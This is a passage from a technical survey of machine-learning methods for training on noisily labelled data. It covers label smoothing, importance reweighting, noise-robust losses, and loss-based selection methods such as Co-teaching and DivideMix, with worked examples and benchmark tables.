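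A correction after training recovers much of the loss. It divides the scores for an input by their overall size and uses the highest result as the confidence measure. In smoothed networks, wrong predictions tend to have larger raw scores than right ones with the same softmax confidence, so the division moves them down the confidence ranking. The correction had little effect on networks trained without smoothing.

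### Model inversion

A model inversion attack uses a trained classifier to reconstruct what its classes look like. To attack a face recogniser, the attacker searches an image generator's possible outputs for a picture that the recogniser confidently assigns to a chosen person. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) used two sets of celebrity photographs to test how smoothing affects these attacks. They counted an attack as successful if a separate classifier recognised the intended person in the resulting picture.

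| Training | FaceScrub, test accuracy | FaceScrub, attack success | CelebA, test accuracy | CelebA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| r = 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| r = −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

In a two-dimensional illustration, a network trained with positive smoothing gave high-confidence predictions only near its training examples, so a search for high-confidence inputs ended close to them. With negative smoothing, the network gave high-confidence predictions almost everywhere, and the search stopped far from any training example.

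Much of negative smoothing's apparent protection came from the weakness of the attack. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the attack's loss and multiplied its learning rate by ten. Success against negative smoothing on FaceScrub rose from 10.5% to 69.2%, while success against an undefended network rose from 82.3% to 96.9%, so negative smoothing still gave some protection.

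The effect also depends on what the attacker wants to reconstruct. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) studies a network split between a user's device and a server, where the attacker tries to recover the user's input. Positive smoothing gave the better resistance in that setting.

### Calibration

Smoothing improves calibration when a network is overconfident, but can worsen it otherwise. Language models often become overconfident during instruction tuning, which trains them on example answers to requests. Smoothing can be applied here because the model predicts each answer one piece of text at a time, and each prediction is a classification over its whole vocabulary. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that smoothing during instruction tuning reduced calibration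 error with a negligible effect on accuracy. The benefit was clear for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights but much smaller for the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. They attribute the difference to the small models' narrower internal layers, which limit how confident a model with a large vocabulary can become.

*Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025) reports that smoothing often increased calibration error on seabed pictures by making the networks underconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number chosen on held-out data, brought the error back to about its level without smoothing.

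But temperature scaling needs clean held-out labels. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a network that is right 90% of the time matches only about 54% of the noisy labels, so scaling on those labels would set its average confidence near 54%.

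## Giving doubtful examples less weight

Unlike label smoothing, which changes the target, reweighting keeps the recorded label and multiplies the example's loss by a weight. A weight of 0.3 reduces the example's contribution to the gradient to 30% of its unweighted size. The weight can come from the noise rates, a small set of clean labels, or the shape of the loss function.

### Weights from the noise rates

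Liu and Tao (2015), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, used importance weighting, a statistical method for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the general rule: divide an observation's probability in the target population by its probability in the population that supplied the sample. With label noise, the two populations contain the same inputs and differ only in their labels. The weight of an input x with recorded label j is therefore

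w(x, j) = P(true class j | x) / P(noisy label j | x)

If ℓⱼ is the loss for label j, the average weighted loss over the noisy labels is

Σⱼ P(noisy label j | x) · w(x, j) · ℓⱼ = Σⱼ P(true class j | x) · ℓⱼ

which is the average loss on clean labels.

With two classes, the noise rates give the weight directly. As before, a is the rate at which class 1 becomes 0, b is the rate at which class 0 becomes 1, and p is the clean probability of class 1. The noisy probability is q = (1 − a − b)p + b. Solving for p and dividing by q gives

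weight of a recorded 1 = (q − b) / ((1 − a − b) q)

and the same steps for the other label give

weight of a recorded 0 = (1 − q − a) / ((1 − a − b)(1 − q))

In the medical archive where doctors miss 30% of cases and never report a false one, a = 0.3 and b = 0. A scan with a 90% chance of showing the disease has a noisy probability of 0.63, so a label of "disease" gets a weight of 1.43 and a label of "healthy" gets 0.07/(0.7 × 0.37), or 0.27. Of every 37 "healthy" labels on such scans, 27 are missed cases and 10 are correct, and the low weight makes the 37 count as only 10. The weight of 1.43 on "disease" labels makes up for the missed cases.

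Backward correction uses the same coefficients for every picture with a given label, so it cannot single out a doubtful one. Some of these coefficients are also negative, which true importance weights never are. Kimura and Hino are therefore only partly right to describe backward correction as a kind of importance weighting that reduces the influence of likely errors.

The weak point of singling out doubtful examples is that it requires an estimate of q for each input. If the network that supplies the estimate has memorised the "healthy" label on this scan and gives it a probability of 0.95, the formula returns a weight of 0.98 instead of 0.27, and the wrong label keeps almost its full influence. The true probability of "healthy" can't be below 0.3 at these noise rates, but if the network's estimate is, the weight is negative and has to be set to zero. T-revision, described earlier, uses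 the same ratio and has the same weakness.

Kimura and Hino note that importance weights can be unstable in practice, and describe stabilizing them by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weights of 1.43 and 0.27 become 1.20 and 0.52. The estimates vary less, but the loss becomes biased.

### Weights learned from a small clean set

Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, avoid the noise rates altogether. They look for the weights that give the trained network the lowest loss on a small clean set. Training a network to the end for every possible set of weights would be impossible, so they approximate the search at each training step:

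1. Take a batch of noisy examples and a batch of clean ones.
2. Make a trial step on the noisy batch, treating each example's weight as a variable that starts at zero.
3. Compute how the loss on the clean batch, measured after the trial step, would change if each weight rose slightly.
4. Give each example a weight proportional to the fall in the clean loss, or zero if the clean loss would rise, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
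5. Discard the trial step and take a real one with the new weights.

The third step uses the gradient of one noisy example, g, and the gradient of the clean batch, c. Giving the example a small weight changes the clean loss by an amount proportional to −g · c, so the example gets a positive weight when g points in roughly the same direction as c.

Suppose the clean batch contains one picture of class 1, for which the network predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The gradient on its scores is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). The noisy batch contains three pictures with nearly the same last-layer features, but the small differences change the predictions.

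| Prediction | Recorded label | Gradient on the scores | g · c | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | Class 1 | (−0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.075 | 0.83 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Class 1 | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.015 | 0.17 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Class 2 | (0.9, −0.95, 0.05) | −0.135 | 0 |

The wrong label gets no weight, and the correct label that the network hasn't learned yet gets the most. This is an advantage over rules that downweight any example with a high loss, which would also downweight the picture in the first row.

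*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a small second network, which takes an example's loss as input and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Each update again starts with a trial step of the classifier, using the current weights. The gradient of the clean loss then passes back through the trial step to adjust the second network's parameters. Finally, the classifier takes its real step using weights from the adjusted network. Since one function serves all the examples, the weights do not fluctuate from batch to batch as they can with Ren and colleagues' method. But two examples with the same loss always get the same weight, even if one is mislabelled and the other is correctly labelled but difficult.

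Neither method assumes a noise matrix, so instance-dependent errors pose no special problem as long as the clean set resembles the rest of the data. However, both methods require that clean set and extra computation at every step.

### Losses with a built-in weight

A loss can also reduce the weight of a doubtful label without a separate estimate. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed the best-known example in 2018, generalised cross-entropy:

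L = (1 − p_y^q) / q

Here p_y is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, and q is now a setting between 0 and 1. The derivative of this loss with respect to p_y is −p_y^(q − 1), and that of ordinary cross-entropy is −1/p_y. Dividing one by the other gives

gradient of L = p_y^q × gradient of cross-entropy

So each example has an implicit weight of p_y^q. As q approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 and the loss becomes cross-entropy. At q = 1, the weight is p_y and the loss is 1 − p_y, which is the mean absolute error apart from a constant factor. The table shows how strongly a label raises the score of its class.

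| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Once the network confidently predicts the true class, a wrong label has hardly any effect, much as with forward correction.

Mean absolute error also has a theoretical guarantee, which Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry proved for symmetric losses in 2017. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all K possible labels is the same constant C for every prediction. For the loss 1 − p_y, the sum is K − 1. For cross-entropy, the sum varies. In the three-class example, it is 3.3 for an even prediction and 6.1 for (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

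Let the true class of an example be y and the symmetric noise rate be ε. The average loss over the labels it may carry is

(1 − ε) L_y + ε/(K − 1) · Σ_{k≠y} L_k

Because the losses add up to C, the sum over the wrong labels is C − L_y. Substituting this gives

(1 − Kε/(K − 1)) L_y + εC/(K − 1)

The last term does not depend on the prediction, and the factor in front of L_y is positive below the tipping point. The noisy loss therefore ranks all models in the same order as the clean loss and has the same minimiser, so there is no need to know ε. For asymmetric noise, the guarantee also requires the best classifier to have a clean loss of zero, which rules out ambiguous inputs (*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*).

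The proof is about average losses, so it does not rule out memorisation. If every training picture has a single label, a network that repeats all the labels, including the wrong ones, has a mean absolute error of zero. Training with this loss also spoils calibration. For the blurred picture with a 70% chance of showing a cat, an answer of "cat" with probability s has an average loss of 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s, which is smallest at s = 1 rather than 0.7.

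### Slow learning and underfitting

Mean absolute error gives little weight to labels that contradict the network's predictions, even when those labels are correct. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so every label has a pull of about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. A higher learning rate would not solve the problem, because it scales every pull equally, and an example that has reached a probability of 0.5 has 25 times the pull of one still at 0.01. The classes that the network happens to learn first therefore dominate training, and it may never begin to learn the others.

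*Symmetrization of Loss Functions* reports that, on CIFAR-100 without added noise, accuracy is 77.3% with cross-entropy and 16.7% with mean absolute error. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where an untrained network gives each class a probability of 0.1. Accuracy there is 93.5% with cross-entropy and 88.8% with mean absolute error. With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, mean absolute error is more accurate than cross-entropy (84.3% against 69.7%), but with 40% asymmetric noise it is less accurate (58.7% against 75.4%).

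### Loss designs since 2024

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions* starts from the observation that any loss becomes symmetric if you subtract its average over all K labels. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives the "unhinged" loss:

−z_y + average of all K scores

where z_y is the score of the recorded class. Apart from its scale, this is the limit of backward correction as the assumed noise rate approaches the tipping point, and equally the limit of ever more negative label smoothing. Its gradient is constant. In the earlier example of 1,000 cat pictures in a ten-class data set, the 800 correct labels push the cat score up by a total of 720 and the 200 wrong ones push it down by 20, however confident the network has become. Mean absolute error resists noise by discounting labels that contradict the network, while the unhinged loss never stops counting those that agree with it.

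The unhinged loss can fall without limit, so the study divides the scores by their overall size before computing it. Two new losses lie between the unhinged loss and mean absolute error. SGCE is generalised cross-entropy minus its average over all labels. α-MAE is the weighted sum

(1 − α) · unhinged loss + αK(1 − p_y)

where α is a setting of zero or more. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent. In the last column, the learning rate stays constant and drops only for the final 5% of training, instead of falling gradually throughout.

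| Loss | No added noise | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 40% | Asymmetric 40%, late drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Mean absolute error | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 | – |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 61.4 | 56.4 | 21.5 | 40.2 | 49.0 |
| Unhinged | 74.7 | 59.9 | 21.0 | 42.6 | 64.8 |
| SGCE | 74.6 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 41.1 | 50.9 |
| α-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 | 42.0 | 65.0 |

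The new losses fix the underfitting and gain up to 18 points at 40% symmetric noise. At 40% asymmetric noise, they do worse than cross-entropy under the usual schedule, but the unhinged loss and α-MAE gain more than 20 points when the learning rate drops late in training. At that noise level, the training schedule matters more than the choice among these losses.

*ε-Softmax* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) changes the network's output instead. It computes the softmax probabilities, adds a number m to the largest, and divides them all by m + 1. With m = 9, a prediction of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) becomes (0.99, 0.005, 0.005). Because every output is now close to certainty, the sum of any ordinary loss over the labels hardly varies, which makes the loss nearly symmetric.

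The modified output changes the cross-entropy gradient in the opposite way to generalised cross-entropy. If the recorded class already has the highest probability, the gradient is multiplied by p_y/(p_y + m), which almost removes it when m is large. If another class has a higher probability, the gradient is unchanged. A wrong label therefore affects training at full strength until its class becomes slightly more probable than the others. After that, the label does little to make the network more confident in the error, and similar pictures with correct labels can more easily reverse it.

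Because the modified output alone fits clean data less well, Wang and colleagues add mean absolute error to the loss. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, mean absolute error alone reached 5.3% accuracy, and the combination reached 70.8% with m = 10,000. At 40% symmetric noise, it reached 59.2%, compared with 37.0% with m = 0, which is ordinary cross-entropy plus mean absolute error. Asymmetric noise requires a much smaller m. At 40% asymmetric noise, accuracy was 48.5% with m = 100 and 7.6% with m = 100,000.

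*Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, modifies squared error by raising the target for the recorded class from 1 to a larger number a. With a = 1, the loss is lowest when the network predicts the noisy class probabilities. If a is large enough, the loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the most common label, which is the true class as long as correct labels are more common than any single wrong label. For ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, a must be at least 9. The full loss adds a normalised cross-entropy, which is the cross-entropy for the recorded label divided by the sum of the cross-entropies for all labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, the modified squared error scored 58.1% alone and 79.5% with this addition. At 80% symmetric noise, the addition made almost no difference.

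The next table compares the designs on CIFAR-10 with the most accurate earlier loss in the same study.

| New loss | Noise | Cross-entropy | Best earlier loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-softmax with mean absolute error | Symmetric 80% | 19.0 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| ε-softmax with mean absolute error | Asymmetric 40% | 75.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 |
| Joint asymmetric loss | Symmetric 80% | 19.7 | 62.3 | 65.4 |
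| Joint asymmetric loss | Asymmetric 40% | 73.9 | 80.0 | 79.5 |
| α-MAE | Symmetric 80% | 32.6 | 61.3 | 62.1 |
| α-MAE | Asymmetric 40% | 75.4 | 78.6 | 77.0 |

The new losses beat cross-entropy by a wide margin under heavy symmetric noise, but earlier losses had already achieved most of that gain, and the new ones add between one and three points. Under asymmetric noise, each new loss scores slightly below the best earlier one. The joint asymmetric loss gained more under instance-dependent noise at a rate of 60%, scoring 75.6% on CIFAR-10 compared with 71.5% for the best earlier loss.

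Part of the apparent gain over cross-entropy also comes from weak baselines. All three studies used an 8-layer network, but *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* tuned the weight decay separately for each loss, which probably explains why its cross-entropy accuracy at 80% noise is 13 points higher than in the other two.

Gains on labels collected from the web are smaller. On the first 50 classes of WebVision, accuracy rose from 66.1% with cross-entropy to 71.3% with ε-softmax, and from 66.3% to 69.8% with the joint asymmetric loss. SGCE started from a lower baseline and raised accuracy from 61.2% to 74.0%. On Clothing1M, where training started from a pretrained network, ε-softmax and the joint asymmetric loss each raised accuracy by about 2.4 points.

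Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, give a more general method that builds a loss for any number of classes from a function of one probability. Their "target separation" takes the loss for the recorded label and subtracts τ times the average loss over the other labels. The resulting losses sum over all labels to 1 − τ times the original sum. At τ = 1 this sum is always zero, so the loss is exactly symmetric, and it equals the symmetrised loss apart from a constant factor. Other values of τ relax the symmetry condition. Their "binary reduction" compares the recorded class with each other class in turn. It rests on a conjecture that when a network memorises errors, the features it learns raise the probabilities of several wrong classes together. On pictures labelled by people, a balanced combination of the two was more accurate than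 either alone.

Hu and Ma also plot accuracy during training on CIFAR-100 for generalised cross-entropy and another noise-tolerant loss. With both losses, accuracy rises quickly, then levels off or falls under several kinds of noise, as you would expect if the symmetry guarantee does not prevent memorisation.

### Weights that lose their effect

The main objection to reweighting is that a large network may end up making the same predictions whatever the weights. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They multiplied the loss for one class by a constant, so that the ratio of the class weights ranged from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs from nine random starting points. They counted how many test pictures the network classified as dogs.

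Early in training, the count followed the weights, but by the end the two had no clear relation. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of the random starting points under a fixed weighting. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine runs before comparing weightings, which removes some random variation. Still, changing the weights by a factor of thousands apparently affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point did.

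The effect of the weights faded slowly, long after the network had fitted all its training labels. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, compared with the usual three or four epochs of training. When they flipped 5% of the labels in each class of the cat and dog pictures, the weights again had little effect on the final network, because it could still fit every label.

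The shape of the loss explains the fading. Let s be the lead of the recorded class's score over the other class. For a confidently fitted example, cross-entropy is close to e^(−s), and a weight w turns this into

w · e^(−s) = e^(−(s − log w))

So multiplying the loss by w has the same effect as subtracting log w from the lead. A weight of 256 subtracts about 5.5. That is decisive when leads are around 5, but without a penalty the leads keep growing as long as training continues, and the shift becomes negligible once they reach the hundreds.

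Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin for any weights between 1/M and M, where M is fixed. The weights change only how fast it gets there. The remaining difference from that boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. For neural networks that separate their training data, they also proved that the margin approaches the same maximum for all such weights as the regularisation goes to zero. This proof requires activation functions such as ReLU and layers without bias terms. If a linear classifier cannot separate the data, the weights do affect the final boundary.

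Xu and colleagues also tested learning the weights together with the classifier's parameters, using only the training data. The weights first grew for examples near the boundary, then drifted to the same value for every example. Ren and colleagues' method instead uses a separate clean set, so the weights are not chosen to fit the training labels. Xu and colleagues also suggest giving high weights to examples near the boundary, since this speeds up convergence. With noisy labels that would be poor advice, because the examples that are hard to fit include the mislabelled ones.

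Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with three random starts, 500 epochs and weight ratios from 128:1 to 1:128. The differences between the networks had disappeared by about epoch 230, when every network classified about half of the test pictures as dogs. Vo also removed up to 15/16 of one class and weighted the loss to compensate. The weights did not correct the imbalance on these pictures, but they did for a small network on an artificial two-dimensional data set.

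Both experiments gave every example of a class the same weight, so neither tested lower weights on individual wrong labels, and there is little direct evidence on label noise. But the theorem allows any positive weight for each example, so its reasoning also applies to wrong labels. A weight of 0.27 on the wrongly labelled scan shifts the lead by only 1.3. A network that can fit the scan separately will still learn the wrong label, but about a quarter as fast.

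### Zero weights, early stopping and regularisation

A weight of exactly zero is different, because it removes the label from the loss. The network's prediction for that picture then depends only on what it learns from the others. In the formula above, log w goes to minus infinity as w approaches zero, so no finite lead can make up for it. The theorem excludes this case by requiring every weight to be at least 1/M. Byrd and Lipton's results support the distinction, since removing examples of one class clearly changed the final predictions, while reducing their weight did not. Small-loss selection gives each example a weight of zero or one, so the objection doesn't apply to the examples it leaves out.

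Learned weights also differ in whether they can reach zero. Ren and colleagues set an example's weight to zero whenever its gradient conflicts with the gradient from clean data, but they recompute the weights at every step, so a wrong label can still get a positive weight in some batches. Meta-Weight-Net's weights can come close to zero but never reach it.

Generalised cross-entropy is more vulnerable because its protection weakens as the network memorises the recorded label. Its implicit weight rises from about 0.04 when that label has a probability of 0.01 to about 0.93 when the probability reaches 0.9. The theorem applies only to losses that flatten out exponentially, so it doesn't cover the unhinged loss, whose gradient never shrinks. With that loss, dividing the scores by their overall size keeps the leads from growing without limit.

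Early stopping preserves the effect of positive weights by ending training while the leads are still small. A low weight slows the memorisation of wrong labels, which leaves more time to stop after the network has learned the common patterns and before it fits the errors. Weight decay preserves the effect by keeping the leads finite. Suppose a network can set the lead for one picture freely, but the loss includes a penalty of 0.005 times the square of the lead. With a weight of 1, the lead settles at about 3.4, giving the recorded label a probability of 0.97. With a weight of 0.01, it settles at 0.4, giving a probability of 0.60. Without the penalty, both leads would grow without limit.

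Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the example weights' effect and dropout did not, presumably because dropout does not penalise large scores. Vo confirmed both results on balanced data, but found that weight decay restored nothing when one class was rare. The example weights also kept some effect after 1,000 epochs in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values for each batch. This effect vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation, and they could not explain why. Since most image networks use weight decay and batch normalisation, and many are trained for only 100 to 200 epochs, positive example weights probably have more effect than the theorem suggests.

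The weights' effect on the trained network then depends on the strength of the penalty and the number of epochs, neither of which has anything to do with the noise. A weight of 0.27 may be exactly right for the scan, but Byrd and Lipton know of no principled way to choose either setting. Kimura and Hino describe an alternative by Lu and colleagues that puts the adjustment inside the softmax, as a temperature that divides the scores. Dividing the scores changes the lead in proportion to the lead's size, so the adjustment does not become negligible as the scores grow.

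## Selecting or relabelling examples by their loss

Giving a mislabelled example a weight of zero keeps its label out of training, but a method must first identify the label as wrong. Small-loss selection treats the examples with the lowest training loss as correctly labelled and trains mainly on them. Relabelling methods keep the doubtful examples but replace their labels, wholly or partly, with the network's own predictions.

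### Why a low loss suggests a correct label

The loss separates correct labels from wrong ones because networks learn the true classes before they memorise the wrong labels. In an untrained network with ten classes, every label has a loss of about 2.3. Suppose that after a few epochs the network gives each picture's true class a probability of 0.8 and spreads the rest evenly. A correct label then has a loss of 0.22 and a wrong one 3.81. Once the network has memorised every label, both losses are close to zero, so the loss no longer separates them.

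The gap in loss between right and wrong labels also depends on the type of noise. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a network that has learned the noisy class probabilities assigns 0.6 to the correct label and 0.044 to each wrong one, so the losses are 0.51 and 3.11. If all the errors go to a single other class, that wrong label has a probability of 0.4 and a loss of only 0.92. Song and colleagues point out that the losses of right and wrong labels overlap heavily under asymmetric noise, where selection works less well.

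### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks of the same design from different random starting points. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch under both networks.
2. For each network, list the share R of the batch with the lowest loss.
3. Update each network on the other network's list.

In epoch t, the method keeps a share R = 1 − ε · min(t/10, 1) of each batch, where ε is the noise rate, which is assumed to be known. At 45% noise, a batch of 128 shrinks to about 70 examples by the tenth epoch. The networks therefore train on nearly all the data at first, while memorisation is slight, and the method drops high-loss examples before the networks can fit them. Exchanging the selected examples between the two networks guards against selection errors. Because the networks have different starting points,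 they make partly different mistakes, so a wrong label with a low loss under one may have a high loss under the other.

The table gives average test accuracy, in per cent, over the last ten of 200 epochs. Pair noise relabels part of each class as the next class. The one-network method is a version of MentorNet, which also selects examples by low loss.

| Data and noise | Plain | Forward correction, estimated T | One-network selection | Co-teaching |
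|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3 | 84.6 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9 | 59.8 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5 | 6.6 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6 | 61.9 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0 | 1.6 | 31.6 | 34.8 |

On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, selection with one network gains 22 points, and a second network adds 3. The second network matters more under pair noise, where it adds 14 points to the 9 gained with one network. Forward correction did better than Co-teaching at 20% noise but collapsed under pair noise, probably because the estimated matrix gave each class its neighbour's row, the failure described earlier for anchor points.

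### DivideMix

*DivideMix* replaces the fixed share with a cut-off computed from the losses, and it goes on using the rejected pictures without their labels. After 10 to 30 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR, it repeats these steps in every epoch:

1. Compute the loss of every training example under one network, and fit a mixture of two bell curves to the losses.
2. For each example, compute w, the probability that its loss belongs to the lower curve. Keep the label if w is at least 0.5 and discard it otherwise.
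3. Use this division to train the other network.
4. Replace each kept label y with w · y + (1 − w) · p, where p is the prediction averaged over two randomly altered copies of the picture.
5. Replace each discarded label with the average prediction of both networks.
6. Sharpen all these targets by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, then train on mixup blends of the pictures.

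Suppose the two curves are equally common, with means of 0.1 and 0.6 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. An example with a loss of 0.25 then has w = 0.75 and keeps its label, but at a loss of 0.30, w drops to 0.45 and the label is discarded.

A picture of class 1 might have the label "class 2" and a prediction of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). If w is 0.6, the fourth step gives (0.36, 0.62, 0.02), which sharpens to (0.25, 0.75, 0.00). With a cut-off of 0.5, the recorded class keeps at least half the weight, so this step can soften a kept label but not overturn it. If w is 0.4 and both networks make the same prediction, the target becomes (0.99, 0.00, 0.00), which corrects the error.

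Asymmetric noise disrupts the first step. The network learns the common errors so quickly in the early epochs that most losses are near zero, and the two curves no longer separate right from wrong labels. *DivideMix* therefore adds a penalty on confident predictions during those epochs, which spreads the losses out.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

The published gains were very large for 2020, but they come from several methods used together. The next table gives final test accuracy in per cent. The symmetric noise rates include labels that were randomly redrawn as the true class, so rates of 50% and 80% mean that 45% and 72% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong.

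| Training | CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.9 | 26.1 | 72.3 | 8.8 |
| Mixup alone | 77.6 | 46.7 | – | 17.6 |
| One network, standard semi-supervised method | 92.3 | 89.1 | 85.2 | 53.9 |
| DivideMix, one network throughout | 93.3 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 56.3 |
| DivideMix, one of the two networks at test time | 93.7 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 57.6 |
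| DivideMix without softening kept labels | 94.2 | 92.7 | 86.3 | 58.2 |
| DivideMix without augmentation | 93.5 | 91.8 | 88.4 | 58.0 |
| DivideMix, complete | 94.4 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 59.6 |

Averaging two networks at test time adds 0.5 to 2.0 points, and exchanging divisions during training adds another 0.2 to 1.3. Augmentation (randomly altered copies of the pictures) adds 0.9 to 3.7. Softening the kept labels matters mainly under asymmetric noise, where it adds 5.8 points. These gains are all small compared with the gain from the third row, which combines selection by loss with MixMatch, an existing semi-supervised method (one that trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together).

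*DivideMix* does not test selection without the semi-supervised part. Its nearest comparison is Co-teaching+, a successor to Co-teaching that trains only on low-loss examples where the two networks disagree. At 50% noise, Co-teaching+ reached 84.1%, a gain of 26 points over plain training, compared with 37 for DivideMix. At 80% noise it reached 45.5%, a gain of 19 points compared with 67. Even perfect selection would leave only 14,000 of the 50,000 pictures at that rate, so the rejected pictures become more valuable. But selection's share of the gain is uncertain. *Jump-teaching*, by Ji, Cheng and colleagues, reports only 61.8% and 22.3% for Co-teaching+ at the same nominal rates, no better than plain training. It reports 67.3% for Co-teaching at 50% noise, five points above plain training rather than the 25 originally reported.

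Mixup alone provides 9.6 of the 13 points that DivideMix gains at 20% noise on CIFAR-10. In that setting, as on Clothing1M and WebVision, *DivideMix* gave zero weight to the separate loss on rejected pictures, so these pictures could affect training only when blended, at the smaller weight, into another picture.

### Relabelling with the network's own predictions

Song and colleagues trace relabelling to bootstrapping, which Reed and colleagues published in 2015. Its target is

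α · recorded label + (1 − α) · prediction

where α expresses trust in the recorded label. The formula resembles label smoothing, but smoothing mixes in the same even spread for every picture, whatever it shows. The table compares the two targets for a picture whose prediction is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

| Recorded label | Smoothing, r = 0.3 | Relabelling, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.97, 0.015, 0.015) |
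| Class 2 | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | (0.27, 0.715, 0.015) |

Relabelling shifts labels that disagree with the network's prediction towards the predicted class, and hardly changes the rest. This can move the decision boundary in ways that smoothing cannot, and the effect may be helpful or harmful.

The formula has less effect than it seems to if p is the network's current output. With the target held constant during the step, the gradient on the scores is prediction minus target, or

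p − αy − (1 − α)p = α(p − y)

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by α, so relabelling of this kind is the same as giving the example a weight of α. If α is the same for every example, the relabelling only lowers the learning rate. To do more, the mixture has to contain some other prediction, such as an average over past epochs, another network's output or a sharpened version of the current prediction.

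One version of bootstrapping rounds the network's prediction to a single class before mixing it with the recorded label. If the recorded label's weight, α, is above 0.5, a network that fits its targets still memorises wrong labels. If α is below 0.5, the network can keep predicting a different class from the recorded label indefinitely, which helps when the label is wrong but preserves early mistakes when the label is correct. Han and colleagues tested this version at 50% symmetric noise, and accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.7% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 25.2% to 22.0% on CIFAR-100.

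Separate values of α for each example work much better. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* set α from a two-part mixture fitted to the losses, as *DivideMix* later did, and added mixup. In the *DivideMix* comparison on CIFAR-10, this method had a final accuracy of 91.9% at 50% noise and 86.6% at 80%, 14 and 40 points above mixup alone. Song and colleagues describe SELFIE, which relabels only examples on which the network's predictions have stayed consistent. They warn that when many classes are easy to confuse, the network can overfit its own wrong replacement labels.

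### When a network confirms its own mistakes

If a mislabelled example is selected once, the network trains on it, which lowers its loss and makes it more likely to be selected again. Relabelling has the same weakness, known as confirmation bias, because training on a wrong prediction as the target reinforces it.

Exchanging selections between two networks offers limited protection. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, Ji and colleagues found that the selections of two networks trained side by side overlapped more than those of a single network in different epochs. Their method therefore trains one network on the examples it selected in the previous epoch. With ordinary small-loss selection, this delay raised accuracy from 59.9% to 69.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 35.3% to 36.2% on CIFAR-100.

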